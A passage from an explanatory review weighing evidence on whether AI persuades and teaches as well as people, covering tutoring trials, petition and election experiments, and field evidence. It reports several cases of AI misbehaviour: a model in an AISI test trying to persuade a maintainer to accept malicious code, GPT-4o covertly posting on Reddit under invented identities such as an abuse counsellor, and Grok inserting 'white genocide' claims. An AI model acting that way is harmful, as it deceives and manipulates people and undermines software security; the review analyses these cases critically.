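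A modern LLM could handle replies that don't fit seven categories. It might still struggle if borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine, one explanation Choi and colleagues suggest. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that models conceded too much compared with people in simulated negotiations. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested 16 LLMs against simulated borrowers with varied personalities, and most did poorly.

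Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found in *Voice AI in Firms* that job applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by human recruiters. The AI followed a more consistent structure and collected more of the information that mattered for hiring. This is encouraging evidence that AI can ask questions well, but interviewing doesn't require persuading anyone to give or spend money.

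Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial comparing LLM and human sales callers. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes how to build an LLM sales agent from recordings of human calls, but recommends using AI for routine tasks and leaving complicated conversations to people. The debt-collection result shows that people did much better than one scripted system, but not how they would compare with a current LLM on the same calls.

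### Signing a petition

Signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than repaying a debt, but a bigger one than moving a slider. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the treatment group, several LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 in the second experiment, tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as protecting trees and letting asylum seekers work. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. People who agreed to sign then had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and accept emails from the organisation behind the petition. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

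The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus. They clicked slightly more in a dull task that raised money for it, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

Giving information about the issue was among the AI's best ways of changing opinions, but it did not get more signatures than other approaches. In the first experiment, telling the model to give such information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, which compared eight approaches, information again ranked among the best for changing opinions but raised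 signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people make a definite plan to sign raised signing by 21.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between an approach's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they had only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight approaches in the second, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The finding also compares approaches rather than individuals, so changing someone's mind may still affect whether they sign.

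A more likely explanation is that the two effects happen in different people. Opinions moved mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Supporters already agreed with the petition but may not have got round to signing it. If so, a charity can't use the AI's lead over debaters in policy arguments, or the greater number of facts it gives per conversation, to predict how many signatures or donations the AI would win.

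These experiments had no human persuaders. The researchers reviewed other petition trials, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that the effects in their own experiments were comparable to or larger than those in many of the other trials. But the trials used different petitions and people, so the comparison is loose. The donation contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is a fairer test, because Claude and the canvassers raised money for the same charity.

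The survey page asked people to sign at a fixed point after the conversation, so the AI did not make the most important decision about timing, which was when to ask. Nobody had a second conversation that depended on the first, so memory and tirelessness played no part. One version came close to testing the choice between alternative messages. It described all the other approaches to the model and let it choose among them during the conversation. This version raised signing by 23.7 points, 2.5 more than the best single approach. With about 1,000 people per version, chance could easily produce a gap that small, so being able to choose may have added little or nothing.

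## Trials in tutoring

Many of the people who signed petitions after talking to an AI already supported the cause. Similarly, most pupils already want what their tutor wants, which is for them to understand the subject. Tutoring is still an attempt to change what someone believes, and it takes much the same skills as selling. The tutor has to work out what the pupil thinks, decide when to give a hint and when to hold back, remember last week's mistakes, and stay patient through repeated attempts. A tutoring trial can show whether an AI has these skills with someone who cooperates, but not whether it could win over someone who disagrees.

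### One wrong answer, two causes

Suppose a pupil called Maya writes that 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6. She has added the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together. She may add all fractions this way. Or she may know to keep the bottom number when both fractions share it, but not know what to do when the bottom numbers differ.

When a student, Maya, gets 1/2 + 1/4 wrong, the tutor needs to find out why. If the tutor asks whether she understands how to add fractions, she will probably say yes regardless, so it is better to ask her for 1/5 + 2/5. If she answers 3/10, she adds the bottom numbers every time, and the tutor needs to show her that the bottom number gives the size of the pieces. If she answers 3/5, she can already add pieces of the same size and only needs to learn to turn a half into two quarters. A tutor who finds this out and uses it to choose the explanation is using planning theory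 of mind with a willing target.

The tutor then has to decide how much to tell Maya. They could show her that 2/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, or they could ask whether 2/6 is more or less than the 1/2 she started with, and wait. If Maya notices that her total is smaller than one of the fractions she added, she has found her own mistake and may catch the next one. If she is tired and about to give up, waiting could lose her attention for the rest of the lesson.

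### LearnLM and its supervisors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online maths platform Eedi, describes a seven-week trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Whenever a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform gave help and then asked the same question again.

A computer assigned 91 pupils to receive pre-written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. It then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training in teaching. The human tutors were 17 experienced, qualified teachers. They also read every message LearnLM drafted and edited it if necessary before the pupil saw it.

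| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right at any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next unit (interval −1.4 to 12.4). The trial therefore doesn't establish that LearnLM was better, but a human lead of more than a point or two is unlikely. On these short-term measures, supervised LearnLM at least matched experienced teachers typing in a chat window.

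It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the supervisors, because no pupil in the trial used LearnLM alone. Supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, and a later check found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so LearnLM supplied most of the teaching. But the supervisors stepped in where they thought it mattered, and 44.3% of their edits, affecting about one draft in nine, changed the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after pupils had found the answer and wanted to leave. Without a supervisor, more of those pupils might have lost interest.

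Novelty probably didn't help LearnLM much, because the pupils' screens looked the same whoever was drafting the messages. The tutors supervising LearnLM may even have narrowed the gap by learning from it. Three of the five tutors interviewed said LearnLM had given them new teaching ideas, which they could then use in their own chats.

The short duration is a bigger limitation. Since each pupil switched between LearnLM and human tutors from one chat to the next, the trial couldn't measure the effect of months with either. Eedi has planned another British trial to measure long-term gains.

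### AI tutors without a supervisor

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard trial of an AI tutor that talked to students directly. In autumn 2023, 194 physics undergraduates studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, using the AI tutor for one topic and attending class for the other. They learned significantly more with the AI tutor, and in less time. In a later conference abstract, Miller and Kestin report learning gains of nearly one standard deviation, and better engagement and motivation.

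However, the trial compared the AI with a class in which students worked together on problems while an instructor gave feedback. A human tutor with only one student might have beaten the class too. The AI also relied heavily on human teaching. According to KQED, Kestin gave it the activities and feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The trial is good evidence that students benefit from getting a teacher's prepared feedback individually and at their own pace, but weaker evidence that an AI can work out for itself what a student needs. Each student also had only one lesson with the AI, so novelty could explain some of their enthusiasm.

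*StudentBench* is a more direct comparison with one-to-one human tutors. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) ran it for Handshake AI in summer 2026, using questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Students took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning, spent an hour on an assigned activity, and then took a matching test with new questions. Some spent the hour in a typed chat with one of 13 AI tutors, which ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Others had a video call with a human expert or watched unrelated videos. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or taught for the exam for at least five years. Human and AI tutors could both see the student's mistakes on the first test, and nobody checked the AI's messages before students read them.

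Scores rose by 6.2 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos, or between one and two extra correct answers. The AI tutors were 0.6 points behind the human tutors, with a 90% interval from −2.2 to 1.0. Northcutt and colleagues had set a margin of about 4.1 points for treating the two as equivalent, and the whole interval falls inside it. The results also met the standard for equivalence in maths alone, but not in verbal reasoning, where the human tutors had the highest average gain.

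The margin of 4.1 points is generous, since an AI tutor could lose two-thirds of its benefit and still be within it. The published interval also looks too narrow for a study with only 140 human-tutored sessions. A simple calculation from the spread of students' gains gives a wider range of about −3 to 2 points, but this is still within the margin, so the overall result holds up reasonably well.

There is some doubt about the random assignment. In the verbal study, 57 of the 79 students with human tutors took the two tests in one order and only 22 in the other, a split that would hardly ever happen by chance. Students with human tutors also began about 5 points lower in both subjects. The researchers adjusted for test order and starting score, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

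The researchers also discarded 186 AI sessions, about one in twelve, because the student had sent too few messages or done too little practice. They describe no similar rule for human tutoring. Discarding these sessions could have made the AI tutors look better by removing students they had failed to engage.

With those reservations, *StudentBench* is the best evidence that an unsupervised AI can match expert tutors, at least for an hour of exam preparation with paid adult volunteers. The cheapest AI tutor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents per session, while a human tutor costs around $75 an hour. In five of the seven topics, the best AI tutor had a higher average gain than the human tutors, but picking the best of 13 after seeing the results tends to overstate how well AI does.

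Xinhua (2026) reported in December on a smaller trial at an English sixth-form college, in which students with a human teacher solved more hard maths problems than those with an AI tutor or a search engine. Megan Ennion, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge, and her colleagues randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to work with a one-to-one teacher, Khanmigo (an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy), or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students worked for two rounds of 20 minutes, and both Khanmigo and the teacher gave hints without revealing answers. The analysis included 149 students.

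Ennion's own account, *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (University of Cambridge, 2025), mentions funding for "a human teacher". If one teacher did all the tutoring, the result may depend heavily on how good that teacher was. The rule against revealing answers may also matter. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* could explain a method in full at any time, whereas Khanmigo had to give a hint that would help the student continue. Finding such a hint depends more on knowing where the student is stuck.

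In December, Cambridge University Press & Assessment similarly concluded that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition (*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, 2026). Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback.

### Practice scores and lasting learning

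Pupils can do very well while a tutor is helping them and still learn little. In 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this at a large Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* puts the sample at nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, who had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version set up to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Everyone then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives these results, relative to pupils who practised without AI:

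| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, and did worse on their own as a result. A second chatbot, which gave hints, avoided most of this harm. Pupils who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI, but apparently learned no more from them. Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have seemed to help. The trial had no human tutors, so it can't show whether a teacher's hints would have taught pupils more.

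The same problem affects the results of the LearnLM trial. Pupils helped by human tutors outscored those given pre-written hints by 26 points when they retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit. LearnLM's lead over hints fell from 28 points to 10. Some of the drop is to be expected because the next unit covered a new topic, but the near-perfect scores on the retried question overstate how much pupils had learned.

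*StudentBench* avoided part of this problem by testing students on new questions without help. But the test came straight after the tutoring, and no group spent the hour practising alone. In the Turkish trial, pupils who practised with a hint-giving chatbot learned about as much as those who practised without it. If an hour of GRE practice alone would also have raised scores by 6 points, AI matched the human tutors only because neither added anything to practice.

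*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of LLM tutors and found that the tutors can improve learning, but that few studies tested whether pupils could apply what they had learned to new problems or remember it later. Chalkbeat describes one trial in which pupils who had practised with an AI chatbot were slightly more likely than a control group to answer similar questions correctly a week later, without AI help. A week is short compared with the months over which most of the AI's effect on policy opinions faded.

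### Explaining well and keeping pupils going

A good explanation doesn't help a pupil who never asks for it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In their daily remedial maths sessions, some pupils used Khan Academy's practice problems with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach them without giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, points out that pupils had little interest in being questioned.

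An AI tutor can also reduce the effort students put into a course. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity in the university's online learning system by 0.90. Perhaps students felt they could skip the course materials because they had the tutor, but the drop in activity alone doesn't show why their grades fell.

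These trials didn't compare AI with human tutors, so they can't show that people would have kept pupils working. Ennion's trial offers some ambiguous evidence on that. After the second round, students with Khanmigo reported significantly more effort than students with a teacher. Khanmigo may have kept them going, as Ennion suggests, or they may have had to work harder because its help was less useful. The teacher's students reported the largest fall in difficulty between rounds, which fits the second explanation.

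Students with the teacher were also less likely to report feeling stressed afterwards (5.8%, compared with 19.2% of those with Khanmigo and 32% of those with the search engine). With 154 usable questionnaires, the first two figures correspond to about 3 and 10 students, so the difference between Khanmigo and the teacher could easily be smaller than it looks. The three groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take on hard problems afterwards.

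*StudentBench* comes closest to measuring explanation separately from motivation. Students had to stay for the full hour to be paid, and the researchers excluded AI-tutored students who hardly took part. Under those conditions, AI tutors roughly matched human tutors. In the Tennessee schools, pupils had to decide for themselves whether to use Khanmigo, and it added little. Together, the trials are much stronger evidence that AI can explain as well as a human tutor than that it can motivate as well as one.

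The Harvard students reported better engagement, but only over a single lesson. Stanford's SCALE Initiative, in *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, notes that consistently seeing the same human tutor improves pupils' engagement, attendance and motivation. None of the trials with human tutors kept the same pupil and tutor together long enough to compare an AI with that kind of relationship.

The speed of an AI tutor's replies may also affect students' motivation. Typical reply times in *StudentBench* ranged from 2 to 31 seconds. In the maths sessions, students sent more messages when the AI replied faster. Those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more practice problems improved more. The pattern was not statistically significant in verbal reasoning, and *StudentBench* did not randomise reply times.

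### Diagnosis, hints and memory

The LearnLM trial barely tested diagnosis, because the platform gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong answer. In Maya's case, the platform would have supplied one explanation for 2/6, and LearnLM would not have needed to ask about fifths. LearnLM did ask pupils how they had reached their answers, as its instructions required, but asking this is a way to teach as well as to diagnose.

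The AI tutors in *StudentBench* had to infer each student's misconceptions themselves, from the student's answers and response times. Their students' gains suggest they did this well enough to be useful. However, the 51 expert tutors who judged the resulting lesson plans only compared one AI's plan with another's, so their ratings don't show whether a teacher would have diagnosed the students better. Adak and colleagues also found little evidence on whether LLM tutors fit their help to what the learner knows. Ennion believes teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration, and at changing their approach in response.

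A fairer test would give teachers and AI tutors the same pupils, with misconceptions researchers already know, and score the question, the diagnosis and the explanation separately. A rise in a pupil's test score doesn't prove that the tutor diagnosed her error, because a long explanation covering every possible mistake might also raise it. KRDO quotes Groot, of Eedi, who would have AI do most of the tutoring and bring in a person when a pupil derails the conversation or has a misconception too persistent for the AI.

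The supervisors' edits are the most direct evidence on the timing of hints, and they suggest that teachers time hints better. This is partly because LearnLM was instructed to teach by asking questions, and different instructions might fix some of it. Khan Academy is trying something similar with Khanmigo. *Learning in the Open* describes a version that offers help when pupils need it instead of waiting for them to ask, and that gives different help before and after they attempt a problem. In the trial with a follow-up a week later, the chatbot also appeared without being asked, and pupils worked more slowly but more accurately. The control group had no AI, though, so the trial can't separate the benefit of well-timed hints from that of having hints at all.

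None of these trials supports a claim about memory. LearnLM received no information about earlier sessions, and one supervisor mentioned having to add the greeting for a pupil she had already helped twice. The *StudentBench* tutors could use a student's earlier mistakes, but only from a test taken minutes before. No one asked AI and human tutors to predict which of several explanations would work best for a particular pupil.

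The trials didn't measure whether human tutors became less patient over a day or a term, though patience is the skill one would most expect an AI tutor to have. LearnLM kept asking questions when pupils were tired of answering them, and a teacher had to spot that they were tired.

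## What is seen outside experiments

Pupils in the tutoring trials used an AI because a school or researcher had arranged it. In the comparison with human debaters, people were paid to argue with the AI. Outside experiments, a persuader first has to find someone who will listen. Researchers disagree about how much of AI's success carries over when it has to find its own listeners, partly because they have much less evidence from ordinary life.

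### The dispute over laboratory results

In an October 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch ranked AI's persuasive ability between that of the median person and the median professional. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and coming up with new religions. AI's influence in the world looks small to Linch, who gives that impression more weight than the experiments, though with moderate uncertainty.

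This verdict combines what AI is able to do with what it has done so far. If hardly anyone has asked an AI to start a religion, the fact that none has done so is only weak evidence that it couldn't. Someone could also accept all of Linch's evidence and still rank AI above professional canvassers, if they count only what happens once a conversation has begun.

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argued in September 2026 that persuading people is the easy part, while getting their attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. These obstacles would limit good uses of AI as well as bad ones. For example, a health service with a chatbot that can talk people out of smoking still has to get smokers to talk to it.

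Tadepalli went further in November 2026, arguing that if AI were more persuasive than experts, that month's elections to the US Congress should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. About 90% of that was Republican money, but the Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted.

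The advertisements are weak evidence about the skill that won the contests, because an advertisement can't answer objections. The polls also couldn't have revealed a modest effect, because polls miss by several points for many reasons, and a voter won over in September would already have told pollsters about their new choice. The results make a large late swing from AI advertising unlikely, but they don't rule out a gain of one percentage point.

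The text messages are more relevant, since they offered voters a real conversation and nearly everyone ignored the offer. But voters also ignore human texters, and Tadepalli gives no reply rate for those texts, so the figure doesn't show that AI is worse than people at starting a conversation.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to find an audience, so they don't show how persuasive their messages would have been if they had reached one.

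Other kinds of influence would never appear in polls. AISI lists reports of state-linked actors using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to recruit more people. During one of AISI's security tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI adds that such cases don't show how effective AI is at influencing people.

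### Voters who talked to a chatbot

The best-known experiments on elections are in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate if the AI had argued for that candidate rather than the opponent.

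| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 pp | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 pp | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 pp | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 pp | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 pp | 2.2 to 10.3 |

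The American conversations also made some people keener to vote. Harris and Trump supporters who talked to an AI on their own side rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked to an AI on the other side. Most of this difference came from people who weren't already certain to vote. Among Harris supporters, it was 5.2 points for those who had been less than certain and 0.5 for the rest.

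The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads* (Particle.news) puts the effect at about four times that of a typical advertisement, implying that an advertisement moves people about 1 point. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was "not huge" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

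The differences in the table aren't directly comparable with the usual figures for advertisements, though. They compare two AIs arguing for opposite sides, while researchers usually compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't. The pro-Harris AI raised her stated vote by 2.1 points, not 3.1, from before the conversation to after it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned people to either a chatbot or a real campaign advertisement. On immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. The newer models tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* have since beaten such advertisements, so the earlier result is probably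 out of date.

Lin and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not the votes they cast. In a real campaign, voters could also close the chat window. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as one reason to doubt that the same effects would appear in a real campaign.

### Seventy-three conversations

Chen and colleagues also tested how many people would talk to a chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's social media platforms offering $1 for a conversation with one. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 typed at least one statement to the chatbot and 73 typed at least two.

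This appears to be the source of the claim, in a Chinese account of an August 2026 *Science* news feature, that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. The wording suggests that the rest refused, but many of them may have just scrolled past the advertisement.

A chatbot can't directly persuade someone who never talks to it, so its average effect on everyone the advertisement reached is:

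average effect = share who talk × effect on those who talk

If the conversations moved those 73 people by 10 percentage points, the average effect across all 8,253 people would be (73 / 8,253) × 10, or about 0.09 percentage points. An AI that persuades well in the laboratory would then have almost no effect on the group as a whole.

An ordinary video advertisement is less persuasive than a chatbot but reaches more of its audience. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain on YouTube, where people can't skip it but don't have to pay attention. The median answer was 14%. At that rate, an advertisement that moved people by 1 point in an experiment would move its YouTube viewers by 0.14 points on average. A chatbot that moved people by 3.9 points in an experiment would move the people it reached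 by only 0.03 points on average if it got the same response as the Meta advertisement.

Simon quotes Chen and colleagues' estimate that a chatbot can win a vote for less money than traditional campaigning can. Chen and colleagues were cautious about advertising, using the lowest estimate any expert gave (1%), but they assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive outside the laboratory as in it. The second row below uses the experts' median instead of 1%.

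| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, keeping 1% of its effect | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, keeping 14% of its effect | $0.05 | 0.7% | $7 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta without payment | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

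For the chatbot, "reached" means the person started a conversation. With the median estimate, advertising is several times cheaper, so the claim that AI wins votes more cheaply depends almost entirely on how poorly ads work outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues also noticed that paid survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta, which suggests that 5% is too high for the two Meta rows.

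A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to advertise to get people to talk to it, but few of its users bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the elections. About 0.51% of the conversations were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75%.

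Even a small share of chatbot conversations can be a large number. Chen and colleagues put the daily users of six leading chatbots at 121 million in March 2025. If each user had one conversation a day and 0.51% of these were about elections, there would be roughly 600,000 election conversations a day. This is only an illustration, since it applies the figure for American Claude users to everyone else, but it suggests that the companies behind popular chatbots have far more opportunity to persuade voters than a campaign with a new chatbot and an advertising budget.

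Using that opportunity secretly would be risky for a company. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users soon noticed. The assistant built by Velez and colleagues was much subtler, but people who used it were still less willing to recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues also argue that outside auditors could catch such steering by regularly giving a chatbot the same prompts and comparing its answers.

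### Could the influence be there already?

One reply to the sceptics is that people aren't yet getting the most out of these models. Linch thinks experiments underestimate what they can do, for practical and ethical reasons. The covert assistant, for example, was given different instructions but no extra training in persuasion. But even the largest gain from such training in the AI Security Institute's study, 51%, would only raise the average in the Meta example from 0.09 percentage points to about 0.13. To make a real difference there, an AI would have to get better at starting conversations.

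Real effects may also be too small to see. Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as their covert assistant's, about 1 point, could matter in a close election. Polls that miss by four points could not detect it. Such a small effect would still be compatible with Linch's and Simon's doubts, since neither claims that AI has no influence.

Campaigns may also be slow to adopt conversational AI. Hackenburg and colleagues published their contest between AI and expert persuaders only five months before the 2026 elections, and according to Tadepalli, few campaigns had chatbots text voters. Campaigns did spend heavily on AI-generated advertisements, which fitted into their existing work. Slow adoption is a good reason not to treat those elections as a fair test of AI in conversation, but it doesn't explain why 98.3% of the voters texted by one campaign's chatbot never replied.

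### The covert test on Reddit

Linch's main evidence that experiments underestimate AI comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had GPT-4o take part through several anonymous accounts. According to Linch, the model's success at changing minds put it at the 98th percentile of real users.

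OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4o on arguments like those on the forum and placed it at about the 78th percentile. OpenAI paid contractors to rate how good the arguments were, while the Zurich researchers looked at whether posters changed their minds. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's method because people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely predict its actual effect. Linch reads the gap between the two percentiles as a sign that the model does better in real conditions than in tests, but because the percentiles measure different things, the gap doesn't show how much ability the earlier test missed.

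The 98th percentile is also a weaker result than it sounds, because it compares the AI with everyone who chose to comment, including people who made little effort, rather than with skilled persuaders assigned to the same posts. A commenter's success also depends on which posts they answer. Every poster had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention or persuade them to reconsider. A delta is a public acknowledgement of a good point, and its effect may not last even a week. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash, so it never went through the usual scrutiny of a published paper.

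The researchers hadn't asked the forum's users for consent, and the AI lied to them about who it was. The identities it invented included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A user who had been abused could have taken advice from a counsellor who did not exist. The false identities also weaken the result, because posters may have conceded out of respect for experiences the AI had made up.

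Linch agrees that the test was unethical but finds it more realistic for that reason, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie as well. That is a fair point about malicious persuaders, but it doesn't make the comparison with human commenters any sounder. Researchers can also study covert persuasion without deceiving people who never agreed to take part. Velez and colleagues' participants, for example, knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information.

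### Techniques nobody asked for

A chatbot may influence people even when nobody has told it to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined which persuasive techniques chatbots use in everyday conversations. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complicated subjects. In 6,000 simulated conversations, an LLM played users who replied in 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, to five models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had ordinary instructions in some conversations and instructions to persuade in others.

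AI models given ordinary instructions used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony, and only people made threats.

The near-perfect score mostly reflects how broad the list of 40 techniques is. It includes encouragement and giving logical reasons, so even a chatbot explaining why the sky is blue could hardly avoid using one. Chatbots also tend to write longer replies than Reddit users, which gives them more room for techniques. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling, even though it was one of the models being examined.

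The audit involved no real users, so it counts techniques but doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. The chatbots also weren't told to favour one side, so their techniques needn't push people in any particular direction. This isn't persuasion by the definition most experimenters use, because nobody intended a particular change. That lack of intent may make little difference to a student who drops a course after a chatbot gives five logical reasons to do so.

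The audit is more useful as evidence of how models adapt to people. The models changed their techniques with the subject, offering encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. But the mix of techniques stayed largely the same across the 15 styles of simulated user, apart from some extra encouragement and support for users who were upset. A good salesperson would probably change approach when a customer started arguing. The models may have done this too by choosing different reasons, but the audit would miss that change because the label "logical appeal" applies whether a reply answers the user's objection or ignores it.

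### Attention, trust and standing

Persuaders in laboratory contests always have a listener. In their ordinary work, the canvassers who faced Claude must often have had to win over strangers who wanted to get away. The experiment did not test this skill, because the participants were already waiting in a chat window. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and contrasts it with a canvasser trying to keep a door from closing.

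Chen and colleagues designed the Meta advertisements themselves, so the low response isn't evidence that AI is bad at getting attention. A fair test would give canvassers and an AI the same list of strangers, let each decide how to approach them, and measure the effect on everyone on the list, including those who never answered.

People in experiments also have some reason to trust the chatbot, because a university's survey suggests that someone respectable is responsible for it. Chen and colleagues suspect that even their response on Meta was unusually high because a university had placed the advertisement. A campaign's chatbot would have to gain that trust itself or rely on people's trust in the campaign, and the campaign's opponents may have none.

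Standing is a person's right to be heard on a particular subject, which may come from experience, reputation or membership of a community. Typed contests take most of it away from human persuaders. Nobody on the other side of the chat could see that a debater was a world champion or that a canvasser lived two streets away. Ruth would lose something similar if she had to sell her cargo bicycles anonymously, because Daniel wouldn't know that she rides one herself and will still be in the shop if the brakes fail.

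An AI may not need some of this. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. He had taught excellent students who couldn't afford to go. Claude had no such experience, but it shifted opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for the teacher, and their effects were still about equal five weeks later. However, Claude had the advantage of being able to reply to people, which the teacher couldn't do on video.

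Claude did equally well whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a person. This is in tension with Tomaino's finding that people argue less with a partner they believe to be an AI, partly because many think it can't genuinely hold an opinion. If he is right, that belief can help an AI in an argument. It is less likely to help when the AI needs people to keep a commitment. The Chinese lender found that borrowers broke more of the promises they made to its automated caller than of those they made to its human callers.
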